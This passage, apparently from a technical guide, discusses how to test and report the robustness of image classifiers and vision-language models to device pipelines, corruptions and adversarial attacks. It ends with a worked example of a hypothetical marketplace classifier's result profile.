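To predict errors in deployment, an operator should test each change at the strength and rate at which it occurs there. This requires field data, which many benchmarks lack. *AegisBench* checks that a measurable property of the image changes steadily from one severity level to the next, but it does not claim that any level corresponds to a real incident. Attack rates are even harder to estimate, because a successful attack encourages more attacks.

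The tester can also adjust the strength of each change until a baseline model loses, say, 10 points of accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich do something similar after testing, by dividing a model's errors by AlexNet's. But a benchmark scaled this way can't show which change is more harmful, since all are equally harmful to the baseline. It also can't include a change of resize routine, which has no adjustable strength.

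For most purposes, the three tests don't need a common scale, because they measure different things. The marketplace can take its phone configurations from customer data, its corruption levels from real uploads and its attack limit from what a seller can submit without spoiling the photograph.

### One score or three?

A single score hides these differences. The table below uses invented figures, all percentages. The first column gives accuracy on the worst phone, the second gives accuracy on corrupted pictures, and the next two give robust accuracy at two attack limits.

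| Model | Worst phone | Corruptions | Attack, 4/255 | Attack, 8/255 | Average with 4/255 | Average with 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 60 | 5 | 0 | 47.0 | 45.3 |
| B | 68 | 50 | 35 | 12 | 51.0 | 43.3 |

Model B wins with the smaller attack limit, and model A wins with the larger one. At 4/255, the attack scores differ by 30 points and the phone scores by 8, so the attack scores largely determine the average, although nobody chose to give them more weight. Rescaling each column to the same spread would remove this imbalance, but a model's score would then depend on which other models are in the table.

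Tang and colleagues measure robustness to the three kinds of change separately, so they could show that different architectures do best on each. The argument for a single score is that a leaderboard has to rank models, and readers given several scores may well average them carelessly. A weighted score is defensible when the weights are real costs. A company that knows how often each condition occurs and what an error costs in each can calculate its expected loss, but it will rarely know this for attacks.

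Otherwise a profile with separate pass criteria is more useful. For pipeline noise, the natural criterion is that no more than a set share of answers differ from the reference on any supported device. The profile should also include accuracy, because the reference can itself be wrong. For corruptions, the criterion is a limit on degradation, such as a drop of at most 3 points at a stated severity. For attacks, it is a minimum robust accuracy within the threat model.

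A pass means less for attacks than for the other two, because without a certificate it holds only until someone finds a stronger attack.

Thresholds are partly arbitrary, and a model that just misses one may be no worse in practice than one that just meets it. The tester should therefore choose the thresholds before seeing the results and publish the measured values with their intervals. Anyone who needs a ranking can order the passing models by their accuracy on undamaged pictures.

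### What a benchmark should report

Settings that few people would think to mention can change how a benchmark ranks models. Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, asked nine vision-language models which of two marked points in a photograph was closer to the camera. They tested each model with the default JPEG compression and with JPEG qualities of 70, 80 and 90. People can hardly see the difference between these versions, but the models' ranks shifted considerably. On MME, a more conventional test, the same four settings caused only one swap in the ranking.

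These rank changes don't necessarily reflect large changes in accuracy. Feng and colleagues' published scores for the depth test are consistent with a set of 85 questions. With the standard settings, the models in second to sixth place answered 66, 66, 65, 65 and 64 correctly, so a change in one or two answers can reorder them. Feng and colleagues recommend fixing and reporting the compression quality, input resolution and number format, and treating models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap substantially.

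Serving engines can reverse close rankings in the same way. On GPQA Diamond, Pape and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B answered five more questions correctly than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Transformers, but one fewer with LMDeploy. The other 19 combinations of engine and benchmark kept the reference order, mostly because the models' scores were further apart.

Readers often can't check which software produced a result. Pape and colleagues searched more than 35,000 papers from five major conferences between 2023 and 2025, and used a language model to identify 9,018 that ran open-weight text models locally. Of these, 2,257 gave no link to code, and only 820 of those (36%) named the engine. The other 1,437, or 16% of the 9,018, gave neither a link nor the engine's name. Even when papers link to code, it doesn't always identify the software. Of 6,098 GitHub repositories, 460 were deleted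 or contained no code, and another 1,778 didn't specify their software environment. The remaining 3,860 did, but may not have given exact versions.

A report on a mixed benchmark should cover at least the following:

| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact weights, number format, and the decoder, resize routine and augmentation used in training |
| Reference pipeline | Library versions, anti-aliasing, the order of all steps, hardware |
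| Other configurations | Every difference from the reference, and the devices or services that use them |
| Corruptions | Code version, seeds, strength, picture size when applied, file format when saved |
| Attacks | Size limit, attacker's knowledge, attack method and settings, whether the attack accounts for preprocessing, success after saving |
| Language models | Engine and version, prompt template, token-selection settings, batch size, caching |
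| Results | Answers for each picture or question, repeat runs, all combinations tested |

The answers for individual items matter because readers need them to count flips and calculate paired intervals.

Models that run on someone else's server are harder to document. Pape and colleagues ask for the provider, the exact model name, the date and all request settings, and advise treating the result as valid for that time. *Position*, a paper addressed to the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes that authors also supply a few test requests with known properties and a script that reruns them. A later reader could then detect that the service had changed but could not recover the old version.

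### Reading one result profile

Suppose the marketplace tests its classifier on 10,000 photographs, half of them showing prohibited goods, and gets these results:

| Test | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Server, undamaged pictures | none | 94.0% accuracy |
| Newer phones | at most 1% of answers differ from the server's | 0.7% (95% interval 0.5% to 0.9%) |
| Older phones | at most 1% of answers differ from the server's | 2.6% (2.3% to 2.9%) |
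| Motion blur, server | drop of at most 3 points | 2.1 points |
| Low light, server | drop of at most 3 points | 6.5 points |
| Low light, older phones | drop of at most 3 points | 9.9 points |
| Attack computed for the server | at least 50% of prohibited goods still flagged | 12% |
| The same attack files on newer phones | none | 41% |

The older phones fail, although their accuracy is only 0.4 points below the server's. Because there are only two possible answers, the 260 changes must consist of 150 right answers that became wrong and 110 wrong answers that became right. Sellers would notice when the app approves a listing that the server rejects, or the reverse.

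How much the low-light result on the server matters depends on how many sellers take dark photographs. If 5% of uploads are that dark, they lower overall accuracy by about 0.3 points, which may not justify retraining. On older phones, the separate drops of 0.4 and 6.5 points add up to 6.9, but the combined drop is 9.9, so the interaction accounts for the other 3.0. A resize routine without anti-aliasing would explain this, because it lets more of the noise reach the network. The engineers should correct the routine and repeat the test before they collect dark photographs for training.

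The server clearly fails the attack test, since the tester already has files that get 88% of prohibited goods past it. The 41% on newer phones doesn't show that they are better protected, because the attack was computed for a different pipeline, and the server makes the final decision anyway. Adversarial training might raise the 12% that the server still catches, but a seller can also photograph the goods from an unhelpful angle or hide them in a box. Given these results, the company could release the app for newer phones, hold it back on older ones until the resize routine is fixed, and have people review listings from sellers with a reason to cheat.
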